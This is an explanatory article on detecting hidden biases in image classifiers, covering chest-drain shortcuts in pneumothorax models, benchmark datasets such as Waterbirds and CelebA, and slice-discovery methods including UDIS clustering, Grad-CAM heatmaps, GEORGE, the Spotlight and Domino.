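# Finding hidden biases in image classifiers with embeddings and heatmaps

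## Hidden biases in image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung". Developers usually judge a classifier by its average performance on images kept out of training. A classifier with a good average can still fail regularly on a recognisable kind of image, often because it learned a cue that happened to accompany the class in the training images.

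Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. Hospital archives therefore hold many X-rays of collapsed lungs with a drain already in place. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier built on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so that the team could score the classifier separately on images with and without one.

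The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the easy cases dominated the overall figure. These cases also mattered least, because somebody had already found and treated them, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

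Drains may not account for the whole gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledged that small untreated collapses are subtle enough that radiologists often miss them too. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of the drains' effect because it also includes lungs that had not collapsed. Its classifier gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains whether or not the patient had the disease, which subtle disease cannot easily explain.

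Newer models show the same pattern, though not uniformly. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that learned from X-rays paired with text, and five detected pneumothorax better on images with drains. The sixth did not, but it performed no better than chance on pneumothorax in a separate collection, so its result is weak evidence that it avoids the bias. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on top of the frozen image network of MedCLIP, one of the five, and measured a much smaller gap (an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without).

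### Embeddings and similarity

The classifiers are neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The last layer computes one score per class, and a function called softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The output of the layer just before it, the penultimate layer, is often used as an embedding, which is a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Olesen and colleagues chose this embedding because the final layer receives no other input, so any cue that affects the prediction must also affect the embedding. But an embedding can also contain information that the classifier doesn't use. Sourget and colleagues could predict patients' sex and age from the embeddings of X-ray models, but they warned that this did not prove that the models used either in a diagnosis.

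Two measures of closeness recur. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two embeddings *a* and *b*: square the difference in each position, add up the squares and take the root. Cosine similarity compares directions only:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The Euclidean distance between the embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 5, but their cosine similarity is 1 because the second is twice the first. The choice of measure can therefore change which images count as neighbours.

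An ordinary classifier embeds only images. CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, uses one network for images and another for text to place both in a shared embedding. Training pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the captions of other images, so a photograph and a phrase can be compared directly. Sourget and colleagues used medical models similar to CLIP to measure an X-ray's similarity to two phrases, "Chest" followed by the name of a disease and "Chest No Findings". They then turned the two values into a probability with softmax. A program can use the same kind of comparison to search for words that fit a whole set of images.

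### Spurious features, slices and groups

A core feature is a visual cue that helps define the class, such as the visible edge of a collapsed lung. A spurious feature is a cue that tends to occur with the class in the training data but doesn't help define it, such as the chest drain. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. For a program that checks whether tubes are correctly placed, the drain is the core feature.

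A spurious feature in the data does not guarantee a biased classifier. "Bias" here means that the classifier relies on such a feature, whether or not a social group is involved. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured images of handwritten digits so that each digit nearly always appeared in its own colour. A network trained on these images to name the digit was only 50% accurate on a test set in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% for a network trained on images without that link. When they reversed the task and asked for the colour, accuracy stayed near 100%. Colour was easier to learn than shape, and the network relied on it in both tasks.

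A slice is a set of images that share a recognisable characteristic, such as all X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains. Nam and colleagues call an image bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the spurious feature would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule would get it wrong. A collapsed lung with a drain is bias-aligned. Collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one are bias-conflicting, and a classifier that relies on drains will tend to miss the disease in the former and wrongly detect it in the latter.

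Each combination of a class and a value of a spurious feature defines a group in the dataset, so two classes and a feature that is either present or absent give four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of these groups. Measuring it requires group labels, which record both the class and the spurious feature for each image.

### Three standard datasets

Researchers test methods for finding biases on datasets whose biases they already know. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. It also used a hair-colour task from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which very few of the men are blond. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) added a harder case from NICO++, a collection of everyday objects and animals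 photographed in different contexts.

| Dataset | Classes | Spurious feature | Correlation | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, landbird | water or land background | 95% | 4,795 |
| CelebA hair colour | blond, not blond | gender | 98% of men are not blond | 162,770 |
| NICO++ | mammals, birds, plants, aircraft, boats, land vehicles | rock, grass, dim lighting, outdoor, water, autumn | 75%, 90% or 95%, in three versions | 7,839 to 9,349 |

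Only 56 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, and 1,387 in CelebA show a blond man. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on each dataset. Test accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% for the worst group; on CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On the training images, accuracy was at least 99.9% even for the worst group. The networks had fitted the rare training images, but what they learned from them carried over poorly to new images, so a search for errors has to use images held out from training.

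Unlike the other two, NICO++ has many bias-conflicting slices per class. Yenamandra and colleagues tied each of the six contexts to one class. In the 90% version, 2,552 training images show mammals among rocks, while each of the other five classes appears among rocks in only 50. Six classes in six contexts make 36 groups, and 30 of them are bias-conflicting. A method that finds only one failure per class will therefore miss most of them.

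Waterbirds and CelebA remain in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on both and on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

### Why group labels are usually missing

Group labels are rare outside such test beds. The most obvious reason is that someone has to look at every image, and in medicine that person may need to be a specialist. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered listing every relevant subgroup in advance and labelling the test images by subgroup. They judged this slow and sometimes practically impossible, and noted that a new treatment can make the list obsolete by leaving a new visual trace.

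Labelling drains has taken considerable effort, even though the cue is now well known in the field. Neither ChestX-ray14 nor CheXpert, another large public collection, came with drain labels. Volunteers and researchers later labelled part of the data by hand, and others used drain detectors to extend those labels to more images. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) used a detector with 97.1% accuracy on its own test set to label the remaining NIH images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a detector for CheXpert and discarded every image with an uncertain prediction. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images by eye and found drains in three that had been automatically labelled as having none. The share of collapsed lungs with drains is also unsettled. It was 80% in the 2020 study, but 49.5% for men and 42.8% for women in the NIH annotations that Olesen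 and colleagues used.

Thorough labelling seems to help. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) evaluated a commercial product trained on labels for 124 findings, including drains. It detected simple pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.981 and did not perform meaningfully worse on patients without drains. The corresponding author worked for the vendor, and the test images came from the same population as the training images, so the result needs outside confirmation.

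The other difficulty, which money does not solve, is that people can only label cues they already suspect. Those 124 findings included drains because people had thought of drains. Comparing performance across recorded attributes such as age or sex has the same limit. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such comparisons cannot expose a failure tied to something the records leave out.

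### The slice discovery problem

Slice discovery is the search for such failures without group labels. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave the problem a formal statement. The inputs are a trained classifier *h* and a set of images *x* with their class labels *y*. The data contain some number of true slices, each of which matches a concept that a domain expert would recognise, and the method receives no information about which images belong to them. The classifier does worse on each true slice *S* than elsewhere, by more than a chosen margin ε:

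average performance of *h* inside *S* < average performance of *h* outside *S* − ε

In their experiments performance meant accuracy, and ε was ten percentage points. The output is a set of slicing functions ψ, each of which takes an image and its class label and returns 1 if the image belongs to the proposed slice and 0 if it does not. The method succeeds if, for every true slice *S*, at least one of its functions satisfies

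P(*S* = 1 | ψ(*x*, *y*) = 1) > β

In words, more than a share β of the images that the function selects must really belong to the true slice.

The methods take class labels as input, and most need them to identify the errors they group, since an error is a prediction that differs from the class label. These methods are called "unsupervised" because they don't have group labels.

Methods are usually scored by precision-at-10. The method ranks the images in a proposed slice by how strongly they belong to it, and the score is the share of the top ten that belong to the true slice it is meant to find. For example, if the true slice is waterbirds on land and seven of the top ten images show waterbirds on land, precision-at-10 is 0.7. When a dataset has several true slices, Yenamandra and colleagues take the best-matching proposal for each one and average the results.

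In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues trained a necktie detector on CelebA portraits selected so that neckties and eyeglasses usually appeared together. The detector correctly found no tie on 99.1% of people without one, but on only 51.9% of tieless people who wore glasses. Their method returned a slice whose top ten images all showed people with glasses and no tie, a precision-at-10 of 1.0.

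The main advantage of the measure is that ten images are few enough for a person to look through. It is also lenient, because it ignores the rest of the slice and counts only the best match, so useless proposals don't lower a method's score if it also makes a good one. Yenamandra and colleagues let their own method propose 36 slices per class.

### From embeddings to a confirmed bias

Most methods embed the images, group them, rank the groups, show the worst to a person, and confirm what that person suspects, in that order. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used an early and very simple version in the drain study. They took the classifier's own embeddings of the test images in one class and divided them into two to five clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres and moves the centres until they settle. They then compared the clusters' error rates and picked one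 cluster with many errors and one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. In a collection of bone X-rays, the same procedure barely separated the images with metal implants, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

Later methods vary each step. UDIS clusters a classifier's own embeddings and adds heatmaps, which mark the areas of an image credited with a prediction, while Domino groups images by their CLIP embeddings, class labels and predictions together. Other methods rank single images or image regions instead of clusters. The person using the method may see a row of example images, a heatmap or a short phrase, and still has to recognise what the examples have in common.

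A slice with many errors need not point to a spurious feature, so a suspected bias has to be confirmed separately. Eyuboglu and colleagues list two other common causes: the kind of image may have been rare in training, or its class labels may have been unusually noisy. Olesen and colleagues tested a bias that their slices led them to suspect. They thought a known gap in pneumothorax detection between men and women might arise because drains were not equally common in the two sexes. On a CheXpert test set with the natural mix of drains, the gap was statistically significant (p < 0.001). When they balanced the share of drains between men and women, it was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

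## Clustering a model's own embeddings and inspecting heatmaps

The drain study clustered the images of one class at a time, into at most five clusters. In *UDIS*, Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) divided a whole test set into many small clusters and added heatmaps to suggest what had gone wrong in each failing one. They presented UDIS as the first unsupervised method for discovering model bias, although the drain study had clustered embeddings without group labels a year earlier. UDIS returns a ranked list of failing clusters, each shown with its heatmaps and a similar cluster that the network classifies well.

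### Building a tree of clusters

UDIS first runs the test images through the network and stores their penultimate-layer embeddings. For two of its three experiments, the team trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network whose embeddings each have 2,048 entries. Images with nearly the same embedding receive nearly the same class scores, so if a cue causes the network to misclassify one image, other images with that cue may have similar embeddings.

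The next step is Ward's method, a bottom-up clustering procedure that Joe Ward published in 1963. It starts with every image as its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. At each step it adds up the squared distances from the images to the centres of their clusters, and it picks the merge that increases this total least. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, give the increase from merging clusters *A* and *B* as

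increase = (|*A*| × |*B*|) / (|*A*| + |*B*|) × ‖*a* − *b*‖²

Here |*A*| is the number of images in *A*, and *a* and *b* are the centres of the two clusters. For two single images that lie 4 apart, the formula gives 1/2 × 16 = 8. For two clusters of ten images whose centres lie 4 apart, it gives 100/20 × 16 = 80. The method therefore merges small clusters before large ones when their centres are equally far apart.

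A test set of *n* images takes *n* − 1 merges, which form a tree with single images as its leaves and the whole test set as its root. The method never undoes a merge, so it may miss the best grouping, but checking every possible grouping would take far too long. Murtagh and Legendre also warn that software packages implement Ward's method differently. Some expect squared distances as input and can produce a very different tree if given plain distances. Anyone repeating a UDIS analysis in another package could therefore get different clusters.

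Although the merges use no class labels, Krishnakumar and colleagues noticed that each split, going down from the root, tended to separate a more accurate cluster from a less accurate one. The errors were concentrated in parts of the embedding space, as the method requires.

### Choosing where to cut

Undoing the last few merges gives a handful of large clusters, and undoing nearly all of them gives thousands of tiny ones. UDIS chooses between these divisions with the silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. For each image, μ_intra is the average distance to the other images in its cluster, and μ_near is the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The image's silhouette is

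*s* = (μ_near − μ_intra) / max(μ_near, μ_intra)

If an image's average distance is 2 to the other images in its own cluster and 5 to those in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. If the distances are swapped, the silhouette is −0.6 and the image would fit better in the neighbouring cluster. The score of a whole division is the average silhouette of all its images, and UDIS chooses the division with the highest score.

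The score requires the distance between every pair of images, or almost 50 million pairs for a test set of 10,000. Krishnakumar and colleagues report that the score rises to a single peak as the merges proceed and then falls. This lets UDIS find the peak with a binary search, which halves the range each round and would need about 14 rounds for 10,000 images. On a dataset with several peaks, the search could stop at a lower one.

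If the network classifies every image in a branch correctly, UDIS treats the branch as one cluster when it computes the score. It also requires each cluster to contain 5 to 100 images, so that a person can look through them. A slice of 600 failing images must therefore appear as at least six clusters, and the person has to notice that the clusters belong together.

### Keeping the worst clusters

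UDIS then discards every cluster whose accuracy is at least two-thirds of the network's accuracy on the whole test set. It keeps a cluster *C* from test set *T* only if

accuracy(*C*) < 2/3 × accuracy(*T*)

The team's smile classifier was 92% accurate, so the cut-off was about 61%. A cluster of 40 images stays on the list if the network classified at most 24 of them correctly. Krishnakumar and colleagues tried several cut-offs and found that, in yes-or-no tasks, clusters with accuracy below 50% reflected systematic errors. They set the cut-off higher so that a person could also examine less obvious failures. UDIS sorts the remaining clusters by accuracy, with the worst first.

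The cut-off is strict for large clusters. UDIS would discard a cluster of 100 images on which the smile classifier was only 70% accurate, with nearly four times its usual error rate. That cluster would count as a failing slice under the ten-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used in their experiments. The cut-off is lenient for small clusters, where two errors in five images are enough, so some clusters will make the list by chance. The worst groups that Sagawa and colleagues measured on Waterbirds and CelebA would both fall below the cut-off if the clustering isolated them.

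### Computing a Grad-CAM heatmap

The ranked list shows where the network fails but not which part of each image influenced it. To find that part, UDIS uses *Grad-CAM*, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed for convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly each place in the image matches a learned pattern. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to match parts of objects and the grid still records where they occur.

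The network first processes the image and computes a raw score *y* for the chosen class, before softmax. Grad-CAM then works backwards from that score to find its gradient for every cell of every feature map, which is the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell changed slightly. The average gradient over the *Z* cells of map *k* gives the map's weight:

α_k = (1/*Z*) Σ_ij ∂*y* / ∂*A*_k(*i*, *j*)

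Here *A*_k(*i*, *j*) is the value of map *k* in row *i* and column *j*. A positive weight means that, on average, a stronger response in that map would raise the class score. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ_k α_k *A*_k(*i*, *j*))

Suppose there are only two maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1. A cell where their values are 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is set to 0. Negative cells are likely to belong to other classes, and when Selvaraju and colleagues kept the negative values, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

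The resulting grid is coarse. In VGG, a common network of the time, it has 14 × 14 cells, each covering about half a percent of the image. A program enlarges the grid to the size of the image and overlays it in colour.

In a ResNet-50, the embedding and the heatmap are both computed from the network's 2,048 final feature maps. The network averages each map over the whole grid, and those averages form the embedding that UDIS clusters. The final layer multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results to get the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues show that in networks of this type, the weights Grad-CAM gives the maps match those of the final layer. The clustering therefore groups images by how strongly each map responds overall, while the heatmap shows where the maps that count towards the class respond.

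Heatmaps had exposed a bias before UDIS. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate in testing. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the team then found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. Somebody had to decide which heatmaps to look at, a choice that UDIS automates by ranking clusters.

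### Comparing a failing cluster with a successful one

UDIS computes each heatmap for the class the network predicted, so on a misclassified image the heatmap marks the areas that supported the wrong answer. A highlighted area is still hard to interpret on its own, because the network may respond to it the same way on images it classifies correctly.

For this reason, UDIS shows a second cluster beside each failing one. It averages the embeddings in each cluster and picks the high-accuracy cluster whose average is closest to the failing cluster's by Euclidean distance. The network represents the two sets of images similarly but classifies only one well, so any visible difference between them might explain the failures. If the dataset has attribute labels, UDIS can also pick the high-accuracy cluster with the most similar mix of attributes. The captions to the published CelebA examples describe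 the comparison clusters as having "similar attributes". Those examples may therefore have relied on labels that a developer searching for an unknown bias would not have.

### Three experiments

Krishnakumar and colleagues first trained the ResNet-50 to decide whether people in CelebA portraits were smiling. The heatmaps highlighted an artefact above the person's head in one failing cluster and the area around the collarbone in another. Neither has anything to do with smiling, so the team treated both as signs of bias.

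The artefact alone can't explain the errors in the first case. Images in the comparison cluster contained a similar artefact, but their heatmaps highlighted the mouth and the network usually classified them correctly. The team suggested that experts might be better at spotting subtle differences between the two sets of images.

For the second experiment, they planted a bias by selecting training images so that people with black hair were more often smiling and people without it were more often not smiling. The classifier trained on this selection was 93% accurate in testing, slightly better than the one trained on the original data, so its average accuracy did not reveal the bias. In the top failing clusters, the heatmaps highlighted the area around the hair. Another failing cluster contained people in hats. The team considered this consistent with the planted bias, since CelebA images of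 people in hats are likely to lack the black-hair label.

The third experiment used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and a DenseNet classifier that other researchers had trained to detect 80 kinds of object. An image can contain several kinds, so UDIS handles one category at a time and clusters only the images in which the network detected it. In the top cluster for "cup", every image contained a screen. The team thought the network reported a cup whenever a screen appeared because cups had often stood next to screens in the training images. For "bed", the misclassified images included some that showed teddy bears but no bed.

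This way of handling COCO has two side effects. UDIS clusters only images with a positive prediction, so all the errors are false positives, and it can't show a slice in which the network regularly misses cups. The cut-off also depends on accuracy over the full test set, most of which may contain no cup. If 5% of the images contained a cup, a network that never reported one would be 95% accurate. For a rare category, the cut-off will therefore tend to be a little below two-thirds, however reliable the network's detections are.

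### How strong the evidence is

The black-hair experiment is the most convincing of the three because the team knew what UDIS should find. But Krishnakumar and colleagues presented the evidence only as pictures, showing ten clusters for each smile classifier and five for COCO. They did not count how many heatmaps fell on the hair or compare UDIS with another method. They also did not report how strongly they had tied hair to smiling, or how accuracy differed between people with and without black hair. If the test set had its natural mix of hair colours, an accuracy of 93% suggests that the network did not rely heavily on hair.

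CelebA has labels for black hair, so the team could have counted how many images in the top clusters went against the planted link. Yenamandra and colleagues, including two of the UDIS researchers, later did this kind of count when they scored slice discovery by precision-at-10 on known correlations. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed a bias score computed from heatmaps and checked it on Waterbirds, where the bias is known. On CelebA, the score pointed to possible confounding features that the dataset's labels do not include.

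No counts support the COCO explanations either. COCO labels beds and teddy bears separately, so a developer could count how often the two appear together in training and check whether the network reports beds that aren't there more often when a teddy bear is present. Covering the screen in the "cup" images and running the network again would be a more direct test. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, point out that a failing slice alone does not show whether the errors came from one misleading cue, several, or a lack of evidence for the right answer in the images. They covered image regions and measured the effect, but their method requires knowing in advance which attribute might be misleading the network.

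Wrong labels are another possible cause of a failing cluster in CelebA. If a group of similar faces is mislabeled, the network can classify them correctly and still appear to fail. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) examined five CelebA labels, including the one for smiling, and estimated that about 15% of the images had errors. Many of these errors concerned beards, so the share of wrong smile labels may be much lower. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people label faces independently and found at least 95% agreement on only 12 of 40 attributes. They also checked the label for a slightly open mouth, which is close to smiling, and estimated that it was wrong for about 20% of the faces marked as having one and 2% of the rest. A person reviewing a UDIS cluster should first check whether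 its labels are right.

With UDIS, a person must also work out what the images in a cluster have in common, which was hard for the artefact. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also clusters embeddings of the test images but automates this step. It takes the embeddings from a separate vision-language model, which handles both images and text, and uses a vision-language model to describe a collage from each cluster in five words, ordered by importance. This makes the clusters quicker to review, but like a heatmap, a description of what the images share doesn't prove a cause.

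### Biases that UDIS cannot find

Krishnakumar and colleagues caution that a failing cluster may come from ordinary training or generalisation error rather than a spurious feature. They add that a real bias may have no meaning a person would recognise, and they leave open how often the discovered biases match known cultural ones.

A more basic limit is that UDIS searches only for biases that lower test accuracy. When a spurious feature helps a network classify test images correctly, those images end up in accurate clusters, which UDIS does not list as failures. In the drain study, X-rays of collapsed lungs with drains would mostly be in such clusters. UDIS could expose the reliance on drains only through errors on other images, such as collapsed lungs without drains. If a test set contained only three of those, they could not form their own cluster, because the minimum size is five.

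Yenamandra and colleagues also object that methods that look only at errors may miss a rare kind of image, because a large network can memorise it without learning to recognise it. UDIS avoids much of this problem by using the test set, but a rare kind of image still has to appear in it often enough to form a cluster.

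## Ranking groups of images by shared errors

UDIS clusters images by their embeddings alone and considers errors only afterwards. A cluster can therefore mix a kind of image that the network often misclassifies with a similar kind that it classifies well. If 15 misclassified images share a cluster with 45 correctly classified ones, the cluster is 75% accurate and UDIS discards it. Other methods use the errors when grouping, so those 15 images can form their own group.

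### Clustering within each class

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) argue that when a classifier does worse on one kind of image within a class, its embeddings must show some trace of the difference, because the final layer receives nothing else. If two kinds of image in a class had the same distribution of embeddings, the classifier would fail on both equally often. When it fails more often on one kind, a larger share of that kind's embeddings must lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction switches from one class to another. The larger the gap in accuracy, the easier it is to separate the two kinds by their embeddings.

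Their method, GEORGE, clusters the embeddings of one class at a time. It first compresses them with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and then chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score. The team found that k-means and similar methods often missed small clusters, which tend to be the rare groups that the classifier gets wrong. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than the best-scoring number and filters out the extra ones that look spurious. It takes errors into account only through an optional input, the part of each embedding that measures how far the image lies across the decision boundary.

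GEORGE then retrains the classifier to do better on the cluster where it performs worst. Across four image datasets, this reduced the error rate on the worst true group by an average of 22%, compared with 51% when the same training method used real group labels. *Beyond Benchmarks* removes class differences differently, by subtracting the class's average embedding from each image's embedding before clustering. The result reflects the surroundings more than the main object.

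### Searching for a region of high loss

Training a classifier means reducing its loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The simplest way to use errors is to list the images with the highest loss, but these often have little in common. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2022) tried this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of the images showed a squirrel holding a piece of pizza and was labeled "pizza".

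The Spotlight looks instead for a compact region of the embedding space where the average loss is high. The region has a centre μ and a precision τ, and each image gets a weight that falls with its distance from the centre:

*k*_i = max(0, 1 − τ ‖*x*_i − μ‖²)

With τ = 0.25, an image at the centre has a weight of 1, an image at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75, and images at distance 2 or more have no weight. The method moves the centre and changes the precision to maximise the weighted average loss:

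average loss = Σ_i *k*_i ℓ_i / Σ_i *k*_i

If the three images in the example have losses of 2, 1.2 and 5, the weighted average is (2 + 0.9)/1.75, or about 1.66. The third image has the highest loss but does not count, because it lies outside the region.

Without a minimum size, the region could shrink to the single image with the highest loss. d’Eon and colleagues therefore require the weights to add up to at least a chosen size, which they set at 2% of the dataset for images. Regions of 0.1% were hard to describe, and regions of 10% included too many images with low loss. To find another failure, the method lowers the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again. The loss of an image at the centre of the first region drops to zero, and an image with half the maximum weight keeps half its loss.

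The team tested the method on a gender classifier for FairFace, a collection of portraits. Five searches returned faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The images in each of GEORGE's clusters had little in common beyond their class. On chest X-rays, the Spotlight found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both patterns were also easy to see in a list of the high-loss images.

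To test the methods against a known answer, d'Eon and colleagues gave random class labels to 50 images of one kind, such as Chihuahuas, among 3,000 photographs in ten broad classes. They measured how well each method recovered those 50 images using the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of them and includes few others. Over 600 runs, the Spotlight typically scored about 0.7. GEORGE did worse because it clusters each class separately, and the random labels had scattered the images over many classes.

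That test provides little evidence about spurious features. The network had never learned the random labels, so the 50 images still lay close together. d'Eon and colleagues warn that a network trained on Waterbirds might mostly represent the backgrounds. Waterbirds on land would then lie among the far more numerous landbirds on land, and any compact region there would contain mostly correct predictions. Clustering one class at a time avoids this problem because it separates the waterbirds from the landbirds.

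### Domino's mixture model

To combine embeddings, class labels and predictions, Domino uses a mixture model, which treats the data as if a random process had produced them from several hidden sources, and then works out which sources would best explain them. Here the sources are slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that each image arises as follows:

1. The process picks one slice *S*_j at random, with probability P(*S*_j).
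2. It draws the embedding *z* from a normal distribution, a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and its own spread in each dimension.
3. It draws the class label *y* from the slice's own label probabilities.
4. It draws the prediction ŷ from the slice's own prediction probabilities.

Once the process has picked a slice, it draws the embedding, label and prediction independently. In a slice of missed collapsed lungs, for example, the label would nearly always be "collapsed lung", the prediction would nearly always be "no collapsed lung", and the embeddings would lie close together.

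Domino chooses the parameters that maximise the log-likelihood of the *n* images:

ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j P(*S*_j) × P(*z*_i | *S*_j) × P(*y*_i | *S*_j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | *S*_j)^γ

It does so by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current parameters to compute the probability that each image belongs to each slice, by dividing that slice's product in the formula by the sum of all the slices' products. The second re-estimates each slice's parameters from the images, weighted by those probabilities.

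The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Suppose two slices are equally common and an image fits both equally well by embedding and label. The classifier got the image wrong, and its wrong prediction has a probability of 0.8 in slice A and 0.1 in slice B. The probability that the image belongs to A is

0.8^γ / (0.8^γ + 0.1^γ)

At γ = 0 the prediction has no effect and the result is 50%. At γ = 1 it is 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. At γ = 10, the value the team used in its experiments, the odds in favour of A are 8¹⁰ to 1, or about a billion to one.

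The embedding can still outweigh such odds, because Domino keeps up to 128 dimensions of a large embedding and each contributes its own factor to the product. If both slices have a spread of 1 in every dimension, B can cancel the odds if its squared distance from the image is about 42 less than the other slice's, an average of a third per dimension over 128 dimensions. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the slices look incoherent and to raise it when the classifier does well on the slices.

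Domino chooses the starting point for expectation-maximisation using the confusion matrix, a table that sorts images by true class and predicted class. For a yes-or-no task, the table has four cells: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Each slice starts with images mostly from one cell. When the team started from k-means clusters of the embeddings instead, the slices mixed images from different cells, such as false positives and true positives.

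Domino fits 25 slices, some of which contain mostly correct predictions. It ranks them by the total difference between their label and prediction probabilities. If 90% of the images in a slice are waterbirds but the classifier predicts "waterbird" for only 20%, the difference is 0.7 for each class and the score is 1.4 out of a maximum of 2. A slice with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives would score 0 even if every prediction were wrong, so the ranking works only if each slice contains mainly one type of error. The Spotlight's loss does not distinguish false positives from false negatives.

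Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried Domino on a standard ImageNet network used as a car detector, which misclassified 155 of 50,000 images. The slices it found included car interiors, cars driving off-road, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. These look like unusual car pictures, which the network might miss even if it relied on no spurious feature. The images in another slice had nothing obvious in common.

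### Separating correct from incorrect images

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a single direction in the embedding space along which images of a class get harder to classify. They embed held-out images with CLIP and mark each one as correctly or incorrectly classified. For each class, they then train a linear support vector machine to find the flat boundary that best separates the two sets while keeping the margin as wide as possible. They give errors extra weight in training because errors are usually in the minority.

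The boundary has a direction *w* and an offset *b*, and the score of an embedding *x* is

*h*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

Dividing the score by the length of *w* gives the signed distance from the boundary. With *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = −1, the embedding (0.8, 0.6) scores 3.8 and lies 0.76 from the boundary on the "correct" side. The embedding (0.6, −0.8) scores −2.4 and lies 0.48 away on the "incorrect" side. Sorting a class by this distance puts the typical failures at one end and the typical successes at the other, so a person can compare the two. The method can also flag a correctly classified image that resembles the errors.

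To test the method, Jain and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones. They selected CelebA portraits with four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The network was about 90% accurate on old men and young women, but only 54% accurate on old women and 57% on young men. The two rarer groups made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged. Judging by the accuracy figures, they made up about 70% of the network's errors, so they were more concentrated in the flagged images than in a plain list of mistakes. The method also picked out these groups more consistently than Domino did.

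However, the team fitted the boundaries on held-out images with equal numbers of all four combinations. An ordinary held-out set would contain fewer examples of the rare combinations.

The score for how well the boundary separates new images also indicates how consistent the errors are. This score rose when the team strengthened the link between age and gender, so it could help a developer decide which classes to examine first.

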